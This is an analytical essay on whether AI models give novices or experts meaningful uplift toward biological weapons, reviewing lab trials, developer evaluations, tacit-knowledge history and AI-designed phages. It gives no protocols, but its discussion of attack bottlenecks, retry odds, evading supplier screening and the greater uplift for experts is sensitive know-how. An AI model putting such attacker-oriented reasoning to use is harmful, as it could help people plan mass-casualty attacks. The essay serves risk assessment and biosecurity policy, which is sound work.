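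Another difficulty is that experts write the test questions. A model taking the Virology Capabilities Test receives a clear account of a failed experiment and a list of possible answers, whereas a novice with a failed experiment has to notice what matters, describe it and ask about it. When scientists on Anthropic's staff tried to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1, they found they needed their own expertise to ask questions that drew out useful information, and their plans were only marginally feasible.

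Judging the model's answer takes knowledge too. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of cold war weapons programmes, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. Deferring to the model raised novices' test scores because it was right more often than they were, but in a long procedure, a single confidently stated error can ruin the result even if the rest of the advice is correct.

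If this is right, AI helps users most when they know enough to catch its mistakes, and trials with novices may miss the greater danger. A biologist who lacks one speciality needs much less help than someone who lacks all of them. But there are far fewer such biologists than novices, and the trials don't show whether any of them would want to cause harm.

The trials are also hard to combine. Gupta (2026) notes that evaluations differ in their definition of a non-expert, their baseline for comparison, their scoring and their criteria for a worrying result. RAND and OpenAI compared AI with the internet. Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools of 2023, and Reflection AI compared its model with another recent one. Comparison with a recent model helps a company decide whether one more release adds to the risk. But if every developer uses it, each new model can appear to add little or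 no risk over the previous one while the models as a group become more dangerous.

### When a failed test could rule out danger

Anson Ho and Arden Berg criticised developers' biology tests in Epoch AI's 2025 *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that developers relied most often on public benchmarks, and that models' scores on these had quickly risen too high to be informative, including on benchmarks meant to capture practical laboratory skill. Since such tests nearly always omit much of the complexity of real work, Ho and Berg thought it hard to say what the high scores implied about weapons. Most of the other tests were so poorly documented that outsiders could not know what they measured.

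Some of this secrecy has a good reason. Reflection AI's graders left key steps out of their marking scheme so that it would not serve as a guide. Ho and Berg allowed for this motive but doubted that it fully explained how little developers disclose.

One reply to their criticism is that the tests could never prove serious danger, but were useful for ruling it out while models were failing them. To replace an expert, an AI must know at least what the expert knows. A model that lacks this knowledge cannot provide much help, whatever else the test leaves out.

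That use has largely disappeared. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards in 2025, it said that better test results meant it could no longer rule out danger.

A simple calculation shows what the tests can still contribute. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous and that every dangerous model passes a test. If 20% of harmless models also pass, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is

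0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

If 90% of harmless models pass, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is only 11%, barely above the original 10%. The numbers are invented, but a test that nearly every new model passes no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest, so developers need other evidence that a model is safe.

Anthropic now relies mainly on human judgment. It already treats its leading models as possibly able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and it now asks whether they could help expert teams make new and far more destructive ones. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, largely because experts found the model's ideas unoriginal and its confidence misplaced. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, agreed that the model was unlikely to have this ability, but noted that the conclusion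 may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check.

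## Laboratory trials: can novices do the work with AI help?

Laboratory results leave less room for disagreement than expert judgments of whether a written plan would work, because cells either survive or die and a machine can count them. In the largest laboratory trial of novices with AI, which Hong and colleagues ran in 2025, people with AI completed the core tasks about as rarely as people with only the internet. Only nine of the 153 participants finished those tasks, but records of how far the others got suggest that AI helped a little, and that bad advice was part of the reason it did not help more.

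### How the trial worked

The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. It offered participants 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attempted five tasks:

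- pipetting, which means measuring out very small volumes of liquid;
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations;
- molecular cloning, here the assembly of two specified DNA molecules from smaller pieces;
- virus production, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself;
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, and a participant had to pass all three to count as a success. The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials, so together they did not amount to making a dangerous virus.

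Participants received an aim for each task but no protocol. They had to work out a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a biologist for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers randomly assigned who would have access to it. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers add to block dangerous exchanges, so refusals are less likely to explain a poor result than they were in RAND's planning study.

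Participants knew which group they were in, but the assessors did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples together before handing them over. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they learned who had AI. After the trial, but before they knew the results by group, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach the original.

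In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials or hide what they were doing, and the cloning task was simpler than much real cloning. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial, says the virus was easier to make than influenza. In other ways the trial was harder, because participants could not study at home, consult anyone or continue after eight weeks. The completion rates are therefore weak evidence of how many novices could make a dangerous virus. The comparison between the two groups is more informative, since both worked under the same conditions.

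### Results by task

AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the main analysis.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.19 |
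| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05, so the cell culture result narrowly missed that threshold. AI users also passed the cell culture task about six days sooner on average.

The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended regularly, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group passed cell culture, a significant difference (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without using a stricter significance threshold. If AI had no effect on any of the tasks and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one falsely significant result would be about 19%.

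Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and AI users were more likely to succeed. Some of AI's apparent benefit in virus production therefore probably came from its help with cell culture. Among participants who passed cell culture, 14 of 53 with AI (26%) and 9 of 42 without it (21%) produced enough virus.

To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. At every step except the last one in cloning, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, and the same people took part in every task. A few able people in the AI group could therefore have put it ahead at many steps. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps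 gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

How much partial progress matters depends on the attacker. Someone with no deadline who gets further in eight weeks may finish in sixteen, but reaching the last step sooner doesn't help an attacker who cannot complete it.

### Combining the tasks

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related but not identical, so results on one task can inform the estimate for another. The model allows for some participants being more able than others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

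For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though only four AI users completed them, against five people in the other group. The estimate depends little on that difference of one person and much more on the many passes and failures on single tasks. This makes it a better guide than the count of completions, provided that help with one task is a fair sign of help with another. But Hong and colleagues built the model after the main analysis had proved too weak to settle much, so it deserves less trust than one they had committed to beforehand.

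The participants' opinions were less favourable to AI. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. AI users could choose among models from three companies, which may have divided their votes, but they still watched a lot of video. Their belief that AI was helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The programmers in METR's trial, by contrast, continued to overrate AI even as it slowed them down. Perhaps AI is harder to overrate in a lab, where people can see that their cells have died.

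### How far the null result should move anyone

The trial had limited statistical power. It would produce a null result 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and 27% of the time if AI tripled them. If AI had no effect, the trial would produce a null result 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% false-positive rate.

Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds and that it does nothing. A null result favours "nothing" by 0.95 to 0.64, or about 1.5 to 1. Belief in the doubling falls to

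0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

| Supposed effect of AI | Chance of a null result | Strength of a null in favour of no effect | Belief in the supposed effect, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds | 64% | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| Triples the odds | 27% | 3.5 to 1 | 22% |

These are illustrations, since people actually consider more than two possibilities. They also discard information, because "not significant" covers everything from a nearly significant benefit of AI to a clearly worse result with it. If AI doubled the odds of success, we would expect about six of the nine successes to be in the AI group, but only four were. That split is about 2.4 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds, and about 6 times as likely as if it triples them. Compared with no effect, a 50% belief in a doubling would therefore fall to about 30%, and a 50% belief in a tripling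 to about 14%.

Even so, people's conclusions depend mostly on their prior beliefs. Given the actual count, a pessimist who was 90% sure of a doubling would still be 79% sure, and an optimist who gave it 10% would drop to about 4%, so both could reasonably say that the trial had not changed their minds.

Experts surveyed by forecasting researchers before the results came out had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, against 12% of the internet group. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That seems the right direction. The single-task results suggest a small benefit, so the trial as a whole is good evidence against AI tripling novices' chance of success and some evidence against AI doubling it, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI made them a third or a half more likely to succeed.

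A much larger trial could give a more precise estimate. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from a base of 6.6%, researchers would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part. They could instead use outcomes that more people reach, such as single tasks or intermediate steps, but these are less direct measures of the ability to make a virus.

### The Los Alamos pilot

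A much smaller trial, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, gave a more favourable result for AI. According to *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, researchers randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1, an older model than those in the Active Site trial. Over three days, each person tried to get harmless laboratory bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and make a protein from it.

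Three of the five people with AI completed all three days on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. People who failed could try again, and after two attempts the AI group was ahead by one person. With such small groups, a first-attempt result at least this favorable to AI would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, given four successes in total. The researchers did not claim that the difference was more than chance. They wanted to learn how to run such a study and to see where people got stuck.

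During their preparations, the researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound, hoping it would guide novices through the manual work. Instead, it distracted them and repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. An expert would have dismissed the instruction at once, but it confused the novices because they had no way of knowing what the machine was supposed to look like. The problem became less common when the researchers switched to o1 and its research tool.

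### Hands, prompts or models

Three explanations for AI's limited help in the Active Site trial have different implications. If manual skill was the obstacle, improving the written advice will make little difference. If participants used AI badly, AI should help more as people get used to it. If the models of mid-2025 were too weak, the result may already be out of date.

The popularity of YouTube supports the first explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, more easily from a demonstration than from text. But the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. Among the core tasks, AI users had their clearest lead in cell culture, which depends heavily on such skills, and were slightly behind in cloning, which involves more work on a computer.

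That was nearly the opposite of what Hong and colleagues had assumed when they planned the trial.

| Core task | Assumed success, internet only | Assumed success, with AI | Actual success, internet only | Actual success, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |

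They had expected AI to add 27 percentage points in cloning and only five in cell culture. AI helped more than they expected in cell culture, and the shortfall was largely in cloning, where participants had to compare DNA sequences and choose the right materials. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but did not request the correct ones any sooner. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, which a lack of manual skill cannot explain.

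Some evidence suggests that participants used AI badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to pass the cell culture task. This comparison is weak evidence because it covered only one task, the estimate was very imprecise, and people whose experiments are failing may ask more questions.

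Better models became available during the trial, but too late to matter much. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Nearly everything AI users learned about designing their experiments came from earlier models.

### Recounting the failures in cloning

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a closer look at the cloning task. They reconstructed what each participant had done from the trial's records, laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI. Before the manual assembly began, participants had to decide which of 17 supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. The researchers concentrated on this decision, which AI should have been able to help with because the answer could be worked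 out entirely on a computer.

In the original data, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials for cloning, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56, about 21%, eventually succeeded. These figures look like strong evidence that hands-on skill was the barrier.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt.

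| Progress of the AI group in cloning | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Assigned to use AI | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the correct pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

More than half of those who requested materials were therefore using a design that could not have worked, however skilful they were. Of the 29 with a workable design, 12 (41%) succeeded. The manual work was still hard, but the failure rate in this group was much lower than the original figures implied.

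No one disputes that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times that they often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues add a count of how many people were working from a design that could not have worked, which changes how much of the failure can be attributed to lack of skill.

The 41% figure is probably too high an estimate of what the whole group could have done. People who find a workable design may also be more careful at the bench. Using each person's last attempt also raises the figure. Someone who began with the right design, failed through clumsiness and then switched to a wrong one would count as a failure of design rather than skill, whereas a successful last attempt had a workable design by definition. Rodriguez and colleagues allow for some of this uncertainty by saying that the success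 rate "could be as high as" 41%.

A wrong design in a notebook also does not prove that the AI gave a wrong answer, because the participant may have left out information, misunderstood the reply or ignored it. The models did make frequent mistakes in the conversations, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models coped much worse with poorly written prompts than 2026 models do. Bad prompting and weak models are therefore partly the same problem, since a stronger model can make up for a novice's vague question.

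The recount of 60, 29 and 12 shows that AI failed to give most of its users a workable design, but it covers only the AI group. The internet group had 14 successes in cloning, two more than the AI group, and its participants also had to choose the right pieces of DNA. Without a matching count for the internet group, the recount cannot show whether AI led people to worse designs than they would have found themselves.

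### What better advice could have changed

A rough calculation shows how much that one decision could have affected the result. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable design and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed cloning instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group, a gap wide enough to look like substantial uplift.

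The effect on the main outcome would have been smaller. If the number completing all three core tasks had increased in proportion, it would have risen from four to about eight, or 10% of the AI group compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Virus production would have stopped most of the others, since only 18% of AI users passed it. This estimate is generous because it uses the high figure of 41%, but 10% is still far below the 40% completion rate that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial. Correct advice on one step doesn't make the next one easier, although better models might give better advice there too.

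Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found. If so, AI can probably now help novices with cloning more than it did in the trial. But nobody has tested how many novices would turn the correct answers into successful experiments.

The researchers who did the recount know the data well, but they also have a stake in the question. SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, and the trial had cast doubt on what high scores on that test mean for novices. The test looks more relevant to real risk if the models failed because they still made mistakes, rather than because written advice is of limited use. SecureBio and RAND staff had also helped design and run the trial, and a SecureBio researcher, Jasper Götting, sat on the independent committee that decided whom to include in the separate analysis of regular attenders.

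The original trial also had a funder with an interest in the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, would have reason to welcome a finding of little uplift. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the blinding would have made it difficult for anyone to steer the result. Rodriguez and colleagues worked without blinding. They knew that everyone they were recoding had used AI and how each attempt had ended. The best check would be for someone without a position in the dispute to recode both groups' notebooks without knowing who had AI or who succeeded.

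### Waiting for a trial of 2026 models

As of November 2026, no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released that year. There also seems to be no such trial with experienced biologists, who could ask better questions and catch more errors. METR's contributor expects trials of expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial as models improve, and that the method could be extended to doctoral students.

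A repeat would have an advantage over the original trial because researchers now know roughly what novices can do with the internet alone. Experts disagreed widely about this before the trial. METR's contributor suggests that an increase of, say, 15 percentage points in a future trial would be much easier to interpret as a result.

The cloning task could help show whether weak models or a lack of manual skill was the main problem. If it was weak models, many more than 29 people should reach the bench with a workable design, and about 41% of them should succeed, as 12 of the 29 did in 2025. If it was manual skill, better advice would still bring more people to the bench, but well under 41% of them should succeed, because the 12 who did in 2025 would have been unusually good with their hands.

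## Tacit knowledge and the other bottlenecks to a biological attack

Many optimists expect better models to help novices only a little in the laboratory, for reasons that do not depend on any particular model.

1. A biological attack takes many steps, and all of them must succeed.
2. Several of those steps depend on know-how that nobody has written down.
3. AI conveys mainly what people have written down.
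4. So AI does little to change the chance of a successful attack.

Few people dispute the first premise. In the second, "nobody has written down" could mean that the know-how can't be written down or that nobody has bothered to do it. An AI trained on text faces a lasting barrier in the first case, but in the second the barrier may shrink every year.

### Where the idea comes from

The chemist Michael Polanyi brought the idea of tacit knowledge into the study of science in the mid-20th century. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his slogan, "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. Polanyi also had a political motive, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. He opposed state planning of science, and the idea that some knowledge is too personal for a state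 to possess gave him a reason for the state to leave scientists alone.

In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge by visiting six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a type of laser already working in the United States. Nobody succeeded from written sources alone, and everyone who built a working laser had learned something essential through personal contact, sometimes without noticing. For example, one wire had to be short, and people who copied an existing laser made it short without knowing that it mattered.

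Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines tacit knowledge as things that scientists can pass on in person but that "cannot be, or have not been, set out" in words, diagrams or formulae. His five kinds of tacit knowledge help to separate what cannot be written down from what has not been. The last column of the table is an inference from his definitions, since he was not writing about today's AI.

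| Kind of knowledge | Why a reader misses it | Could AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it secret, or the journal has no room for it | Yes, if another source contains it |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't know what to mention, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | Partly, if the model asks good questions or can see the work |
| Ostensive | Someone has to point, demonstrate or let the learner feel it | Partly, through a camera, but not by touch |
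| Unrecognised | The expert does it without realising that it matters | Not until someone discovers that it matters |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak grammatically | No, the learner has to practise |

Personal contact can also give people confidence that a method works. Collins followed a Glasgow group trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. The group failed for months but kept trying because it had worked beside a Russian scientist and trusted him. It succeeded in 1999, some 20 years after the original measurement. A novice whose experiment keeps failing must similarly decide whether to trust an AI's advice enough to keep trying.

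### What past weapons programmes show

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons designers retired without training successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Their history of the bomb supports the claim that plans are not enough to build one. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though its scientists had worked on the original.

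But both countries got the bomb, so these cases are evidence of delay. The delay also had other causes, since the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Dennis also compares two laboratories within the United States. Livermore, the country's second weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with all the written knowledge of the first, and its first two tests failed. Missing tacit knowledge could explain the failures, but so could the new designs and materials that Livermore's designers were trying.

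Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also left open the possibility that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. That exception matters for terrorism because a terrorist may settle for a weapon that no army would accept.

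The fullest case for a barrier in biology comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on past weapons programmes. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that information and expertise did not guarantee success even in the large American and Soviet programmes. Results also depended on how managers organised the work and on the social environment. Secrecy made matters worse by restricting the spread of knowledge within a programme. Her later book of the same name draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It describes development as slow and expensive, with results that rarely met expectations, partly because living organisms respond unpredictably to handling.

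The Soviet programme is good evidence that money and staff do not guarantee a state an effective weapon. It is weaker evidence about a small attack, since a state usually wants weapons that its forces can store, transport and rely on. It also gives little reason to think that outsiders would notice a secret programme in time. According to a review for the Arms Control Association, people abroad knew very little about the Soviet work until a scientist defected in 1989, 17 years after the treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature.

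Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is closer to the kind of attacker people now worry about. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, but in 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Poor delivery limited the deaths. One study of the cult, quoted in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, suggested that biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical weapons, which chemists might manage to make from documents.

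That explanation fits the outcome, but we can't tell from one group whether missing know-how or bad organisation was to blame. Ouagrham-Gormley found the same organisational constraints in Aum as in the state programmes. Collins would also object to such a sharp division between chemistry and biology, since he thinks people need tacit knowledge even to use a bread machine that comes with instructions. Nobody in Aum could ask an AI why an experiment had failed, so the case helps establish how hard the work is without AI, which is the baseline for measuring uplift, but not how large the uplift would be.

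### Putting the know-how into words

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the second premise. They divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities and ask whether a model could explain each one in words, reasoning that any ability it can explain is not tacit. They then question three models from 2024 and judge that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

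Brent and McKelvey's main human example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist with no real scientific training who built a bomb in 2011 using information from the internet. They assert that his work was more complex than handling cells and DNA in research on animal viruses. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, notes that he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly solve unexpected problems. He appears to have developed the know-how himself through trial and error.

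Breivik's case shows that a determined person can sometimes do without a teacher. But he worked with chemicals, and if the study of Aum is right, chemistry is easier to learn from documents than biology. His success is also weak evidence of the odds, because people who try something similar and fail seldom leave a record. Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote in their conversations, but no novice tried to carry it out. In the 2025 laboratory trial, newer models still led many novices to the wrong materials.

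SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak, with four colleagues, make a more limited objection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026). They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but object to grouping it with skills that people learn quickly.

| Skill | Time needed to learn it, by SecureBio's estimate |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
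| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They point out that the United States awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

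Most of those people had teachers, proper equipment and no need for secrecy, so the numbers are evidence that the skills are common, but not that someone can easily acquire them alone. In the 2025 trial, which is a rough check on the estimates, most novices learned to pipette within eight weeks, but very few completed all three core tasks. That result is compatible with the estimate of "weeks to months" for whole protocols if the time needed is usually months.

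The essay is also hard to use as an argument about AI, because if basic skills are enough and people can acquire them in weeks without AI, then AI adds little at that step and the danger existed without it. The essay gives good reason not to count on inexperience for protection, but it leaves AI's contribution to a later essay in the series. AI would matter more for the skills lower in the table, which take years to learn, but SecureBio says the simplest route does not require them.

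Images and video could weaken the third premise, that AI conveys mainly what people have written. A model with a camera feed might correct a hand movement or notice unhealthy cells, as a supervisor would. Laboratory evidence does not yet support the stronger claim, made in a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, that AI can already help users replace tacit knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. Video guidance distracted the novices in the Los Alamos pilot, and neither that study nor the larger trial tested how well a current model can coach someone by video.

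### Buying or automating the work

An attacker may not need a skill if a machine or a hired laboratory can do the work. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA that at first required a technician with "golden hands". Now a laboratory can buy a machine and train people to use it. Collins also lists packaged equipment as one way a craft becomes routine.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that a model had designed experiments and an automated laboratory had run them. This suggests that AI can take part in laboratory work without relying on a novice's manual skill. But the laboratory belonged to a company that knew what the experiments were for. An attacker would have to deceive such a company or build their own laboratory.

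An attacker who hires a laboratory doesn't need the skill to do the work, but the laboratory's staff might refuse it or report it. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can also check orders for dangerous sequences. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University want the law to require such checks because the present safeguards are voluntary, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Automation helps attackers more if some suppliers do not check orders.

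Buying equipment avoids those questions, but the buyer still has to run it. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Iraq bought key equipment for its nuclear programme and still needed time to learn to use it. Olvera makes a similar point about biology. An incubator may run half a degree too warm, which a colleague would notice in a normal laboratory. No training text could mention that incubator's fault, although a model might help find it if the user reported the right symptoms.

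Predictions that technology will soon make laboratory skill unnecessary are also older than today's AI. In 2014 *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* challenged the common belief that synthetic biology was "de-skilling" the field and so making misuse easier. PCR shows that de-skilling does happen, but only to one technique at a time, and an attack requires several techniques.

### What is wrong with multiplying the steps

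Olvera's figure of less than 1% assumes that the seven steps are independent, but people who complete the earlier steps are probably more capable than average and so more likely to complete the later ones.

Suppose that three of the seven steps depend on one skill, and that the half of attackers who have it complete all three. The chance of completing the whole series is then 0.5^5, or about 3%, four times Olvera's figure. An attacker who pays a reliable supplier to do two of the original seven steps has the same 3% chance.

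Three tries at each step would raise the figure to 39%, but only if failures never expose the attacker. Suppose instead that discovery ends the attempt, and that d is the chance of discovery after a failure. The chance of completing one step is

0.5 × [1 + 0.5(1 − d) + 0.25(1 − d)^2]

and the chance of completing all seven is that number to the seventh power.

| Chance of discovery after each failure | Chance of completing all seven steps |
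|---|---|
| 0% | 39% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 5% |

Even when half of all failures expose the attacker, one who can retry is more than six times as likely to succeed as one who gets a single try at each step. The figures are invented, but they suggest that anyone estimating the risk should consider police and suppliers as carefully as laboratory skill.

The steps also differ by route. Olvera acknowledges that an organism found in nature does not require DNA assembly, but says turning it into a large-scale weapon is a hard engineering problem. An attacker can choose the route that best fits his skills, so the average difficulty of all routes overstates the difficulty he faces. But the easiest route may also do the least damage. A risk estimate therefore needs a separate probability and death toll for each route. AI will have the largest effect on routes where it removes the last difficult step.

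Dependence between steps can also lower the attacker's chance of success. Money spent on one step is not available for the next, and every supplier is another possible witness. The objections to the 1% figure are sound, but they do not give a better one.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

The main laboratory trials have studied novices, but experts may gain more from AI because they need help with fewer steps. For example, an expert who can reliably do five of the seven steps and has a 50% chance at each of the other two would have a 25% chance of completing all seven. If AI raised those two chances to 90%, the expert's overall chance would rise to 81%. The same help on two steps would raise the overall chance of a novice, who has a 50% chance at each step, from 0.8% to 2.5%.

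Both are about 3.2 times as likely to succeed as before, but the expert's chance of success has risen by 56 percentage points and the novice's by fewer than two. For AI to add as many successful attacks by novices as by experts, 32 novices would have to attempt an attack for every expert who does. The ratio might be that high, because very few experts seem to want to carry out a biological attack. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks are extremely rare.

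The Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguishes "diffusion" from "amplification", which are roughly the risk that AI spreads dangerous abilities to more people and the risk that it makes capable people more dangerous. A test of one can miss the other. Brent and McKelvey criticize existing benchmarks for overlooking help to both skilled people and novices. Written exercises suggest that AI can provide specialist knowledge that a biologist lacks, but no published laboratory trial appears to have tested whether the resulting plans work better when experts carry them out.

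A team can also fill gaps in its skills by recruiting, though Ouagrham-Gormley's findings suggest that it then has to organise the recruits well and in secret. AI might reduce the number of recruits a team needs, leaving fewer people who could inform the police. No trial has measured that advantage, and trials that test novices individually can't measure it.

Specialised biological software is still more useful to people who know the field. A reporter for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, and struggled to make sense of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects AI agents to run such tools for users within a few years and explain the results in plain language. Expertise would then matter less at the design stage,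 but someone would still have to build and test the design.

### The dispute over AI-designed viruses

In a study published in *Science* in August 2026, a team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and tested the designs in a laboratory. The models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learn from genetic sequences much as chatbots learn from text.

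The team generated thousands of candidates and built 285 of them, of which 16 (5.6%) produced working viruses. Xinhua reports that some killed bacteria better than ΦX174, a well-known natural virus, and that a mixture of them killed bacteria resistant to ΦX174. Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature* reports that some had 67 to 392 mutations absent from their closest natural relative. The researchers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals or plants from the training data.

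Critics dispute how much the AI designed. Before generating anything, the models were given extra training on 14,266 genomes from ΦX174's family. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a rebuttal by a pseudonymous blogger with some academic background in bacteriophages, compares this to training a chatbot on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then giving it the opening line. A variation on the same poem would mainly show that the chatbot had learned that poem.

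The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, asks whether 16 working viruses and 269 duds count as a success or a failure. He adds that there would be far less data for harder goals, such as making a virus grow faster.

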